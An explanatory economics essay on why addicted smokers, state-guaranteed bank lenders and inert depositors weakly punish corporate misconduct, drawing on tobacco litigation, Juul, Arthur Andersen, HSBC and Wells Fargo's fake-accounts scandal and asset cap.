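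The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, goes further by requiring WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that ask for it. WhatsApp began doing so in Europe in November 2025 with two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, the rivals that privacy-minded users are most likely to want, have declined to connect because they fear it would weaken their protections. The Act also makes phone owners choose a browser from a list. Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, from a low level.

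In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing cloud customers to move their data out, as a European law on switching providers was coming into force. That law, the Data Act, bans switching charges altogether from January 2027. Companies that leave must still pay to rewrite software they built around one provider's tools.

Social networks remain mostly closed. The Digital Markets Act does not require Facebook or X to exchange posts with rivals. Utah passed a law in 2025 that would let people take their contacts and posts to another network and stay in touch with those who remain, but it was not due to take effect until July 2026.

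## Tobacco companies and addicted customers

A law like Utah's may help people leave a social network, but it would not help smokers, who can already change brands at any shop. Nicotine keeps them buying, and every cigarette company sells it, so a smoker may distrust the manufacturer, want to stop and still buy another pack.

*Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a national survey of American smokers. In 2022, about 68 per cent wanted to quit and 53 per cent tried during the year, but fewer than 9 per cent stopped for at least six months.

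### Wanting to quit next year

Nicotine changes a regular smoker's brain so that she feels restless and irritable without it. This withdrawal acts like a switching cost that grows with use, and changing to another company's cigarettes doesn't end her dependence.

Withdrawal also comes before the benefits of quitting. Suppose quitting would cause a smoker discomfort equivalent to $600 over the next few weeks and bring her $1,000 worth of better health and saved money in later years. Suppose also that she gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate, a tendency economists call *present bias*.

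| When she would quit | Cost as she weighs it, $ | Benefit as she weighs it, $ | What she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 600 | 500 | Keep smoking |
| Next year | 300 | 500 | Plan to quit |

She sincerely plans to quit next year, but when next year comes, the first row applies again. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi built a model of smoking on this idea in 2001. The leading earlier model, by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, assumed that smokers foresee the effects of addiction and stick to their plans, which makes it harder to explain why so many try to quit and fail.

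Now suppose the smoker learns that the manufacturer lied, and no longer giving it money would therefore be worth another $100 to her in later years. This raises the value she puts on quitting today to only $550, so she keeps smoking. She would quit only if her disapproval were worth more than $200, and below that level s in the inequality G > p(sV + F) is zero. News that smoking is deadlier than she thought could have a larger effect, because it raises the health benefit of quitting.

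### How smokers respond to prices

Economists have measured how strongly smokers are addicted by observing how they respond to price increases. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman estimated in 1994 that a permanent 10 per cent price increase reduces cigarette consumption by about 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. *Addicted to Nicotine*, a review for an American health institute, also puts the long-run effect at about double the short-run one. The effect grows because smoking less this year weakens the habit next year. Young people are more sensitive to price than older smokers.

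Such weak responses make price increases profitable. Suppose the industry sells 100 packs at $5 each, of which $3 covers tax and production, leaving a total profit of $200. If every company raises its price by 10 per cent, to $5.50, sales fall to 96 packs and profit rises to $240. After the long-run response, profit is still $231. But a company that raised its price alone would lose more customers, since smokers can switch brands.

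### A settlement that smokers paid for

The cigarette companies lost most of their remaining credibility in the 1990s. In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In a 1963 memo that leaked soon afterwards, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson had written that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". Legal settlements then forced the companies to open their files, an estimated 40 million pages according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. The files showed that the industry had known about health risks.

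State governments had meanwhile sued the companies to recover the cost of treating poor smokers. Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) puts the cost of these settlements at about $250 billion over 25 years. The agreement also banned cartoon characters and outdoor advertising, and closed two of the industry's trade associations.

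The payments depend mainly on how many cigarettes a company sells each year, rather than on how many it sold while it was deceiving people, so they work like a tax of about 40 cents a pack. The largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the agreement. Viscusi and Hersch conclude that smokers bear most of the cost, so many of the people the companies had misled ended up paying for the settlement. The companies still lost some sales because of the higher prices, though the US Department of Agriculture's research service reported that consumption had fallen less than expected (USDA ERS, 2003).

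A new company with no past wrongdoing to pay for could have undercut the old ones by 40 cents. To prevent this, the agreement gave states a strong financial reason to pass laws that made newcomers pay at the same rate. A newcomer that had done nothing wrong could hope to get its money back after 25 years. One argument for these laws was that cheap new brands would have undone some of the health benefit of higher prices. But the laws also protected the companies whose conduct had led to the agreement. Philip Morris had 49 per cent of the American market in both 1998 and 2005.

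The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. Several states sold bonds that they would repay from future settlement money. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading smokers of "light" cigarettes, and the company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. The value of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20 per cent because investors doubted that Philip Morris could make its next settlement payment. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict. Between 2000 and 2005 the states spent only 3.5 per cent of their settlement money on tobacco control.

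The settlement did not end the companies' legal troubles. Before 1998 they had never paid damages to an individual smoker. Afterwards juries began to award very large sums. One jury awarded a woman $28 billion, which courts later cut to less than $30 million. Viscusi and Hersch suggest that the size of the settlement persuaded jurors that the companies must have done something terrible, and led them to consider damages in the billions.

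### The racketeering judgment

In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main cigarette companies had broken the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. She found that they had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and their marketing to young people.

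The government originally wanted $280 billion of the companies' past profits. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that this part of the law allowed only measures to prevent future violations, so Kessler could not order the companies to pay it. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish statements correcting their earlier claims. After years of appeals over the wording, the statements began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017. Kessler had confirmed the worst accusations against the industry but imposed almost no financial penalty.

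### Fewer cigarettes, more profit

Philip Morris's parent company changed its name to Altria in 2003, and in 2008 it split off its foreign business as Philip Morris International. In 2006 Altria sold about 183 billion cigarettes in the United States and made an operating profit of $4.8 billion on them, or 2.6 cents each. In 2024 it sold about 69 billion, and its smokeable products division, which also sells cigars, made nearly $11 billion, or about 16 cents per cigarette. Consumer prices rose by about 55 per cent over that period, so the profit on each cigarette almost quadrupled in real terms.

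Altria is still raising prices faster than it loses sales. In the third quarter of 2026 its cigarette sales fell by 2.9 per cent, while higher prices added 4.4 per cent, according to AlphaSense's *Altria Group Inc Earnings*. Its operating margin on smokeable products was 64.5 per cent. Adjusted for changes in wholesalers' stocks, Altria's sales fell by 4 per cent, less than the 5 per cent fall it estimated for the industry.

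Companies elsewhere have found this harder. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* estimates that most of the large producers it studied maintained or increased their real gross profit per cigarette between 2008 and 2016. Over the next seven years, the figure fell by 29 per cent at Japan Tobacco and by more than half at Gudang Garam of Indonesia. It rose at Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco, but their profits include a growing amount from heated tobacco and e-cigarettes.

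Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who compile long records of investment returns, found that tobacco was the best-performing American industry for shareholders between 1900 and 2014, returning 14.6 per cent a year against 9.6 per cent for the market. Altria's shares have done less well since 2017. On 28 July that year the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to cut the nicotine in cigarettes to a non-addictive level. The shares fell by more than 9 per cent in a day, even though the plan was years from taking effect. Investors evidently thought that much of Altria's future profit depended on addiction. The FDA did not formally propose the rule until January 2025.

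### What reduced smoking

Smoking has nevertheless declined sharply. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4 per cent in 1965 to 14.0 per cent in 2017, according to *State-Specific Prevalence of Quit Attempts Among Adult Cigarette Smokers* (Walton, Wang and colleagues, 2019). By 2022 it was 11.6 per cent. Smoking fell even more among high school students, from about 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2019.

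Higher prices probably explain a good part of this. The *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, which estimates the effects of tobacco policy, puts the average inflation-adjusted price of a pack at $1.75 in 1993 and $6.60 in 2019. It assumes that a 10 per cent price rise immediately reduces smoking by about 4 per cent among people aged 18 to 24, and by only 1 per cent among those aged 35 to 64. If those responses held over the whole increase, prices alone would have cut smoking by about 40 per cent in the younger group and 12 per cent in the older one.

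The same model assumes that a strictly enforced ban on smoking in indoor workplaces reduces smoking by 6 per cent. An earlier version, *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*, assumes that a ban in restaurants reduces it by another 2 per cent. In Brazil, smoking fell by about half between 1989 and 2010. A related model attributes nearly half of the effect of government policy there to higher prices, about a seventh each to indoor bans and advertising restrictions, and somewhat less to health warnings.

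These divisions depend on what the researchers assumed about each policy, so they are not independent measurements. Kenkel, Lovenheim and Nesson, three economists who reviewed the field, describe the evidence as mixed on whether policies caused the decline or accompanied a wider trend. *Price Isn't Everything*, a study of smoking by pregnant women around tax increases, shows that taxes tend to rise when other influences on smoking are also changing, and that ignoring those influences greatly exaggerates the effect of the tax. For example, people in a state who turn against smoking may both smoke less and elect legislators who tax it.

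### Indirect costs of a bad name

If so, the companies' reputation may have hurt them through politics. Twenty states raised their cigarette taxes by a dollar or more per pack between 1998 and 2008, and Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. Legislators probably found these measures easier to pass because few voters trusted the companies. But they also wanted revenue and knew that smoking killed people, so it is hard to say how much the industry's dishonesty contributed.

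The evidence about young people is better. In 2000 a foundation created by the 1998 settlement launched "truth", a national advertising campaign telling teenagers that tobacco companies had lied to them and wanted to hook them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas where teenagers saw more and less of the campaign, and attributed to it about 22 per cent of the fall in smoking among students between 1999 and 2002. They could not assign the advertisements at random, so other differences between the areas may have contributed. But the cigarette company Lorillard took the campaign seriously enough to fight the foundation in court, where it argued that the advertisements broke a clause in the settlement against vilifying the industry, and lost in 2006.

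A teenager who has never smoked faces no withdrawal, so even mild disapproval of tobacco companies may be enough to keep her from starting. An industry with a bad reputation can therefore keep most of its current customers while gradually running out of new ones. The bad reputation takes decades to reduce sales, and by then the managers responsible have long since retired.

Tobacco companies also seem to pay senior staff more. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found in 2018 that chief executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned more than those at comparable companies, and interpreted the difference as compensation for stigma.

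Some investors refuse to hold tobacco shares, which may have raised returns for those who do. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable companies, and that the shares earned higher returns. The boycott may have kept share prices low, which would make it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later attributed the higher returns to the companies' unusually high profitability and cautious investment instead. Altria rarely needs to sell new shares anyway, and it regularly buys back its own, so a low price lets it retire more of them for the same money. The Californian pension fund CalPERS, which began selling its tobacco shares in 2001, had missed about $3 billion of gains by the end of 2014,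 according to its consultants.

### Why Juul collapsed

Juul's customers were also addicted to nicotine, yet the company lost almost all its value within four years. Its e-cigarette went on sale in 2015 and by late 2018 accounted for about three-quarters of e-cigarette sales in American shops. That December Altria paid $12.8 billion for a 35 per cent stake, valuing Juul at about $38 billion. But by then one in five high school students was using e-cigarettes, and parents and regulators blamed Juul's sweet flavours and youthful advertising.

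Altria had to explain to its shareholders why the investment was shrinking, so its accounts give a rough guide to the causes.

| Quarter | Reduction in value, $ billion | Altria's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2019 | 4.5 | The FDA was likely to remove flavoured products, and some states and cities had banned them |
| Fourth, 2019 | 4.1 | More lawsuits against Juul |
| Third, 2020 | 2.6 | Lower expected prices and slower growth in profit |

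On this account, regulators and lawsuits caused most of the loss, and the e-cigarette market caused a smaller part. The categories overlap, though, because the rules and the lawsuits were both responses to teenage vaping. A wave of lung injuries in 2019 also frightened customers away from e-cigarettes, although investigators traced most cases to illicit cannabis products rather than to Juul.

Juul later settled with most of the states for more than $1 billion in total. The FDA ordered its products off the market in June 2022, suspended the order within two weeks, and authorised them in July 2025. Altria had already given up its stake in March 2023, after valuing it at $250 million at the end of 2022.

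Rivals made the regulators' action much more damaging to Juul. Under pressure, Juul withdrew its fruit flavours and then mint, and in early 2020 the FDA restricted flavours in e-cigarettes with replaceable cartridges, like Juul's, but not yet in disposable ones. Users who wanted flavours could switch to disposable brands such as Puff Bar. In 2019 Juul was the usual brand of 59 per cent of high school students who used e-cigarettes, but by 2021 its share was below 6 per cent, and Puff Bar's was 26 per cent. Most of the students who left Juul for other brands were probably following the flavours rather than punishing the company.

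Smokers could have switched brands just as easily, but almost every large cigarette company had taken part in the same deception. Liggett, a small company, came closest to being an exception. It broke with the others in 1997 by admitting that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. Its share of the American market rose from 1.3 per cent in 1998 to 2.2 per cent in 2005, but honesty may have had little to do with the gain, because Liggett sold cheap brands and the settlement exempted it from payments on most of its sales.

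## Wells Fargo and banks protected by the state

Smokers' addiction protects a cigarette company's sales, but its lenders still lose money if it goes bankrupt. Lenders to a very large bank may be safer, because they can expect the government to repay them if the bank's collapse would disrupt payments and credit across the economy. Banks borrow most of the money they lend and invest, so their lenders should be well placed to discipline them, but this implicit guarantee gives lenders less reason to try.

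### What a rescue is worth to a lender

A lender wants extra interest to cover the loss it expects if the bank fails. In simplified form, the rate it needs is

extra interest = d × (1 − b) × L

where d is the chance that the bank fails within a year, b the chance that the state then rescues its lenders, and L the share of the loan they lose without a rescue. Elliott (2016), writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, uses 40 per cent for L as a fairly typical loss for a senior bondholder.

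Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and lenders would lose 40 per cent of their money if it failed without a rescue. To cover that risk, they would ask for 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent a year. If they put the chance of a rescue at 90 per cent, they need only a tenth of that, 0.08 per cent. The guarantee therefore saves the bank 72 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point) a year.

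| Chance of failure in a year | Extra interest with no rescue, basis points | Extra interest with a 90% chance of rescue, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 4 |
| 2% | 80 | 8 |
| 4% | 160 | 16 |

The guarantee also reduces the cost of becoming riskier. A bank with $500 billion of such debt whose chance of failure rose from 2 to 4 per cent would pay another $4 billion a year without the guarantee, but only $400 million with it. Elliott notes that even a 1 per cent chance of failure usually goes with a junk credit rating, so the guarantee is worth little to a sound bank in a quiet year and a great deal in a crisis.

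Misconduct affects this calculation only if it makes the bank more likely to fail. If cheating customers doesn't threaten the bank's survival, lenders have little financial reason to care about it, whether or not the state backs the bank.

### How large the advantage has been

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2014), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, compared the interest that American financial firms paid on their bonds between 1990 and 2012 with how risky the firms were. Riskier firms generally paid more, but the link was much weaker for the largest ones. The largest were no safer than the others. Very large companies outside finance had no comparable advantage, so size alone can't explain the largest financial firms' advantage.

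The researchers also studied events that gave investors reason to revise their expectations of a rescue. Borrowing costs fell more for large financial firms than for small ones after the government rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, and rose more for large firms after it let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, fail in 2008. On average, the largest institutions saved about 30 basis points a year on borrowing, and more than 100 in 2009. Acharya and colleagues valued the whole subsidy at about $30 billion a year.

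Investors may believe that the state will rescue large banks even if it has never bailed one out. Canada has no history of bank bailouts, yet *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (Beyhaghi, D'Souza and Roberts, 2025) found that large Canadian banks paid roughly 70 to 80 basis points less for funding than small ones, after adjusting for risk.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to end such expectations in the United States. It gave regulators a way to wind up a large failing firm and make its creditors bear the losses, and new rules required large banks to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money. In their 2014 paper, Acharya and colleagues found that the Act had not significantly changed investors' expectations. But in *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) used data up to 2020 and found that after 2012, bond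 prices responded to risk about as much at large firms as at small ones.

Other researchers agree that the guarantee has weakened but doubt that it has gone. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) used the prices of shares, options and debt to infer how likely investors thought the government was to rescue six large American banks, including Wells Fargo. Before the financial crisis, investors put the chance of a rescue at about 95 per cent, according to *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. That chance later fell to as low as 80 per cent, but still averaged about 87 per cent.

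This small change has a large effect because lenders care about the chance that a bank will *not* be rescued. In the formula, when b falls from 95 to 87 per cent, 1 − b rises from 5 to 13 per cent, which makes the extra interest 2.6 times as high. Berndt and colleagues estimate that, for a given risk of insolvency, the banks' cost of borrowing from professional lenders rose by roughly 170 per cent, to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

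*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2025) uses a different model to explain why large American banks paid 34 basis points more on unsecured debt after 2010. Lower expectations of a bailout added 28 points and weaker finances added 18, while stricter capital requirements subtracted about 12. Neither study observes investors' beliefs directly, so both depend on how well their models separate the risk of failure from expectations of a bailout.

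Depositors also seem to respond to size. *Bank Financial Restatements and Market Discipline* (2018) examined American banks that had to correct misreported accounts. Depositors withdrew money, especially those with balances above the federal deposit insurance limit, but larger banks lost less. The study suggests government guarantees as a possible reason.

### The failures of 2023

EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note on an early version of the work by Berndt and colleagues, warned that nobody yet knew whether governments would impose losses on creditors when the next important bank was about to fail. Governments faced that decision in March 2023.

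Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest American bank, had lost heavily on bonds when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning. Two days later the government guaranteed in full every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which regulators had also just closed. It did not protect the banks' shareholders and bondholders.

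The state protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors even though few people had thought of the bank as too big to fail, so depositors at other medium-sized banks could reasonably conclude that the state might protect them too. Many still moved their money to the largest banks.

Credit Suisse was much bigger, and international regulators had classed it among the world's most important banks. It had gone through years of scandal, including spying on its own executives and large losses from dealing with reckless clients. In the last quarter of 2022, clients withdrew about 111 billion Swiss francs. Many were rich people with balances far above any insured limit, and other private banks were eager to have them. A bank can therefore lose its customers' trust and business even when it has state backing.

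The Swiss government arranged Credit Suisse's sale to UBS in March 2023 and supported it with public guarantees. Credit Suisse's shareholders lost most of their money, and regulators wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses. Ordinary bondholders lost nothing, although the official plan for such a failure would have imposed losses on them. The rescue kept the bank's business running and protected most of its lenders, but it did not save the firm or its managers' jobs. None of the largest American banks failed in 2023, so the Dodd-Frank procedure for such a failure is still untested.

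### Arthur Andersen, whose clients left at once

Prosecutors have a similar problem with large firms. A criminal conviction that destroys a firm also hurts employees and customers who did nothing wrong, and if the firm is a large bank, it may hurt the whole economy. American prosecutors often cite Arthur Andersen as the example to avoid.

Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees, audited Enron, an energy company whose false accounts came to light in late 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice. A jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

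Some clients, including Delta Air Lines and Merck, dropped Andersen before the charge became public, and hundreds followed before the verdict. Switching was easy because companies appoint their auditor every year and four other large firms offered the same service. A new auditor usually has to learn how the client's business works, but whole groups of Andersen's staff were moving to its rivals and could take that knowledge with them.

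Andersen's clients also had a self-interested reason to leave. A company pays for an audit partly so that investors will believe its accounts, and an auditor known for shredding documents adds little credibility. The accounting researchers Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that share prices of Andersen's other clients fell after it admitted the shredding, though later researchers attributed much of the fall to unrelated news about the clients' industries.

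Andersen collapsed because of both the damage to its reputation and its criminal prosecution. Federal rules bar a convicted firm from auditing listed companies, so even clients that trusted Andersen had to prepare for its disappearance. The scandal and the charge came within months of each other, so it is impossible to say how many clients would have left without the prosecution.

Andersen's collapse made its rivals harder to punish. When prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, only four large accounting firms remained, and a second collapse would have left three. KPMG paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement and stayed in business.

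### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. The bank had also handled payments for customers in countries under American sanctions, including Iran and Sudan. HSBC paid $1.92 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, and accepted an outside monitor. Prosecutors suspended the charges under a deferred prosecution agreement, the type of deal Boeing later received, and dropped them after five years.

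Republican staff of a House committee reported in 2016 that senior Justice Department officials had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute HSBC, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. Britain's finance minister had also warned American officials about the possible consequences. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in March 2013 that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". Two months later he insisted that no bank was too big to jail.

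The legal scholar Brandon Garrett collected federal cases against companies to see whether large ones are treated differently. Listed companies and their subsidiaries made up more than half of the firms that obtained deferred prosecution or similar agreements between 2001 and 2012, but only a small minority of those convicted. In about two-thirds of the agreements, prosecutors charged no employees. Large firms may also get these agreements because they have better lawyers or can show more convincing reforms, so the pattern doesn't prove that prosecutors were afraid to convict them.

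The danger that a conviction would destroy a company was probably smaller than Andersen's fate suggests. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found no listed company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Prosecutors may have taken to court only companies strong enough to survive in those years, but several large banks have pleaded guilty since. BNP Paribas did so in 2014 over sanctions, and JPMorgan and Citigroup in 2015 over the manipulation of currency markets. All three kept their customers and licences, helped by regulators who waived some of the automatic consequences of a conviction. The waivers removed both the risk of collapse and much of the punishment.

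### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Wells Fargo's misconduct did not threaten its solvency, so the case is a better test of how customers respond to a scandal than of how lenders do. In 2016 it was the third-largest American bank by deposits, with more than 6,000 branches, and analysts admired its skill at selling several products to each customer. Managers wanted eight products per household and set daily targets for branch staff. Sweet (2025) recalls in *Wells Fargo let out of the doghouse as Fed lifts restrictions* that the bank called its branches "stores".

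Employees who could not honestly meet the quotas opened accounts without asking the customer, sometimes moving money from an existing account to make the new one look real. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for this over five years but kept the quotas. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on staff in December 2013, but the story drew little national attention.

On 8 September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million over unauthorised accounts. *The Case for Holding Megabanks Accountable*, by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, added $35 million and the Los Angeles city attorney $50 million. The first estimate was about 2 million accounts, which a longer review in 2017 raised to roughly 3.5 million.

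The fake accounts improved a figure that Wells Fargo regularly reported to investors, the number of products its average household used. Fees were a smaller part of the gain. Regulators found that about 100,000 of the first 2 million fake accounts had cost customers some $2.4 million. The staff who opened the accounts were mostly trying to keep their jobs.

### What customers did

*Wells Fargo opens fewer accounts after scandal, but deposits still climb* (Koren, 2016) reports the bank's figures for October, the first full month after the announcement. These figures give a good picture of how customers reacted.

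| Measure, October 2016 | Change from October 2015 |
|---|---|
| New checking accounts | −44% |
| Credit card applications | −50% |
| Checking accounts closed | +3% |
| Consumer and small-business deposits | +7% |

Few existing customers left Wells Fargo, but account openings were 44 per cent lower than in October 2015. The bank attributed the decline to customers' reaction to the scandal. However, it had also just abolished its sales quotas, and some of the accounts opened in October 2015 were presumably fake or opened under pressure, so the real loss of new customers was smaller than 44 per cent. Business was still weak at the end of the year, when the bank announced plans to close at least 400 branches by the end of 2018 (Fortune, 2017).

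The consulting firm cg42 thought that Wells Fargo could lose as much as $212 billion in deposits and $8 billion in revenue within a year and a half (Shen, 2016, *Wells Fargo's Scandal Could End Up Costing Bank $8 Billion*). Deposits instead rose by $92 billion, or 7.9 per cent, between June 2016 and June 2017. This matched JPMorgan's growth and exceeded the 5.2 per cent growth for all American banks (Banking Exchange, 2017).

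The bank's deposits grew more slowly in the following year. Bankrate reports that they grew 10.9 per cent over the two years to June 2018, which implies growth of less than 3 per cent in the second year. By then regulators had limited the bank's size, so it is hard to separate the effect of customers' choices from the effect of the limit.

Some public bodies did leave Wells Fargo. Seattle's council voted in 2017 to stop banking there, mainly over the bank's loans for the Dakota Access oil pipeline, but the city found no other bank willing to take its accounts and renewed in 2018. A household could choose among nearly 6,000 insured banks, but few of them could handle a large city's payments.

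### Fines and departures

The bank's chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned in October 2016. The board took back about $69 million in pay from him and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. Regulators later banned both from banking, and Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received probation. Stumpf's successor, Tim Sloan, left in 2019 under pressure from Congress. Most executives in scandals have lost less, and managers at other banks could see that they might lose their bonuses as well as their jobs.

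The penalties grew as more problems came to light. Wells Fargo had charged borrowers for car insurance they didn't need, and in 2018 it admitted that hundreds of customers had lost their homes after a software error. The *Wells Fargo Tracker* (2023), a list of the bank's offences by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, includes the last two settlements below.

| Date | Who received the money, and why | Amount, $ million |
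|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Regulators and Los Angeles, over fake accounts | 185 |
| April 2018 | Regulators, over car insurance and mortgage fees | 1,000 |
| December 2018 | The states, over several of these practices | 575 |
| February 2020 | Justice Department and securities regulator, over fake accounts | 3,000 |
| December 2022 | Consumer bureau and customers, over car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts | 3,700 |
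| 2023 | Shareholders, over misleading statements about reforms | 1,000 |

These six payments total about $9.5 billion. The bank made roughly $125 billion in profit from 2016 to 2022, even though the pandemic almost eliminated its 2020 profit. The 2020 settlement was another deferred prosecution agreement, so Wells Fargo also avoided a conviction.

### A limit on growth

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banking groups, ordered Wells Fargo to keep its assets at or below their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it had improved its management and controls. No bank had faced such a limit before. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said that Wells Fargo would not expand "until it is able to do so safely" (Better Markets, *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

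A bank's assets are mostly loans and investments, and deposits fund much of them. When companies and households built up cash during the pandemic, other banks could take the extra deposits and lend or invest the money. Wells Fargo had to turn some large depositors away because of the Fed's asset cap, although the Fed relaxed the cap for emergency loans to small businesses.

The cap on Wells Fargo lasted until 3 June 2025. Between the end of 2017 and March 2025, Bank of America and Citigroup together grew by about 44 per cent, and JPMorgan by about 72 per cent. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis of large American banks, found that each of Wells Fargo's peers had grown by at least 18.5 per cent.

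If Wells Fargo had also grown by 44 per cent, it would have had about $860 billion more in assets by 2025. It earned about $1 of profit a year for every $100 of assets, so the extra assets might have brought in $8.6 billion a year, almost as much as the six payments combined. This rough estimate is probably too high. A bank takes its best opportunities first, so additional assets earn less than average, and some rivals used their pandemic deposits to buy bonds that soon lost value. But even a third of that sum each year would be a heavier penalty than most of the fines.

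Investors took the cap seriously. On the first trading day after the announcement, Wells Fargo's shares fell by 9 per cent while the S&P 500 fell by 4 per cent, an abnormal return of about −5 per cent, or a loss of some $15 billion. The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's lowered the bank's rating by one notch a few days later. After the fake accounts came to light in September 2016, the shares fell by about a tenth within a month but recovered by mid-November, as bank shares rose after the presidential election.

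The cap therefore seems to have punished Wells Fargo more than either the fines or its customers did. The Fed pushed business to rival banks, as customers would have done by leaving, even though they had been willing to stay. The cap also avoided the dilemma over HSBC, because Wells Fargo stayed profitable and kept its licence, so the Fed could make the penalty severe without risking a collapse. And the cap kept limiting the bank's growth for as long as it delayed its reforms, whereas a fine stays the same however slowly a firm changes.

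Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the Fed lifted the cap after reviewing the bank's reforms and outside assessments of them, and that the shares surged. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters objected that misconduct at the bank had continued. Charlie Scharf, chief executive since 2019, announced a $2,000 award for each of the bank's 215,000 employees. Wells Fargo's assets passed $2 trillion for the first time later that year.

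### Why most customers stayed

*Trust as an Entry Barrier* (Yang, 2021) tested how the scandal affected trust and borrowing by comparing counties where Wells Fargo held a large share of deposits with counties where it held little. The scandal made people more suspicious of banks in general. Where Wells Fargo's share was one standard deviation (10.4 percentage points) higher, the chance that someone expressed confidence in banks fell by about three points, from an average of 30 per cent.

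Their behaviour changed much less. The same difference in exposure raised the share of mortgages from online lenders by only 0.15 percentage points, from an average of 7.6 per cent. If the effect grows in proportion to exposure, a county where Wells Fargo held 40 per cent of deposits would have seen a shift of only about half a point. Counties where JPMorgan held a large share of deposits showed no such change, which suggests that the scandal, rather than a general decline of large banks, caused the shift. According to UC Davis, where Yang teaches, a later version of the study found a somewhat larger effect, with customers in exposed areas 4 per cent more likely to use non-bank lenders.

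Yang found almost no effect on deposits, and in the university's summary she says deposit insurance is the likely reason. Insurance explains why nobody rushed to withdraw money, though a solvent bank would probably not have faced a run anyway. It doesn't explain why customers preferred Wells Fargo to its rivals, because the same insurance covered their money at almost any other bank, including small ones.

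Switching costs explain more of why customers stay. Someone who changes banks has to redirect her salary and every automatic payment, and a missed payment can lead to a penalty. A new customer has none of this to undo, which fits the bank's figures for October 2016. *Depositors Disciplining Banks* (Homanen, 2018) cites research that found switching costs discouraged Swiss depositors from withdrawing money during the financial crisis, whether or not insurance covered it.

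The best evidence on switching costs comes from a different controversy, over bank loans to gun manufacturers. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, activists published lists of banks that had made such loans, including Wells Fargo. *Politically Polarized Depositors* (2026) compared these banks with others in the same counties and found that their deposits grew by 1.8 percentage points a year less than they otherwise would have. The result holds when Wells Fargo is excluded. Growth slowed by a further 1.6 to 2.2 points where a bank without ties to gun manufacturers had a branch nearby, typically within about 0.8 miles.

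Homanen's own study found a similar reaction to banks that financed the Dakota Access pipeline. Their deposit growth was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower, and the effect was stronger in states the pipeline crossed and in environmentally minded counties. Wells Fargo was one of these banks, but its fake accounts became national news in the same months, so the effects of the two scandals on its deposits are hard to separate.

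These studies show that some depositors will leave a bank over conduct that costs them nothing, which is evidence against the view that people don't care. But the effects are small. If deposit growth falls by two percentage points, the bank still has about 98 per cent of the deposits it would otherwise have had.

Many of Wells Fargo's customers probably also stayed because the scandal mattered little to them. Home buyers choose a lender for each mortgage and can easily switch, yet few borrowers in exposed counties did. Most customers had no fake account, and most of those who did had paid no fee for it. Customers may also have expected the bank to behave well while regulators were watching.

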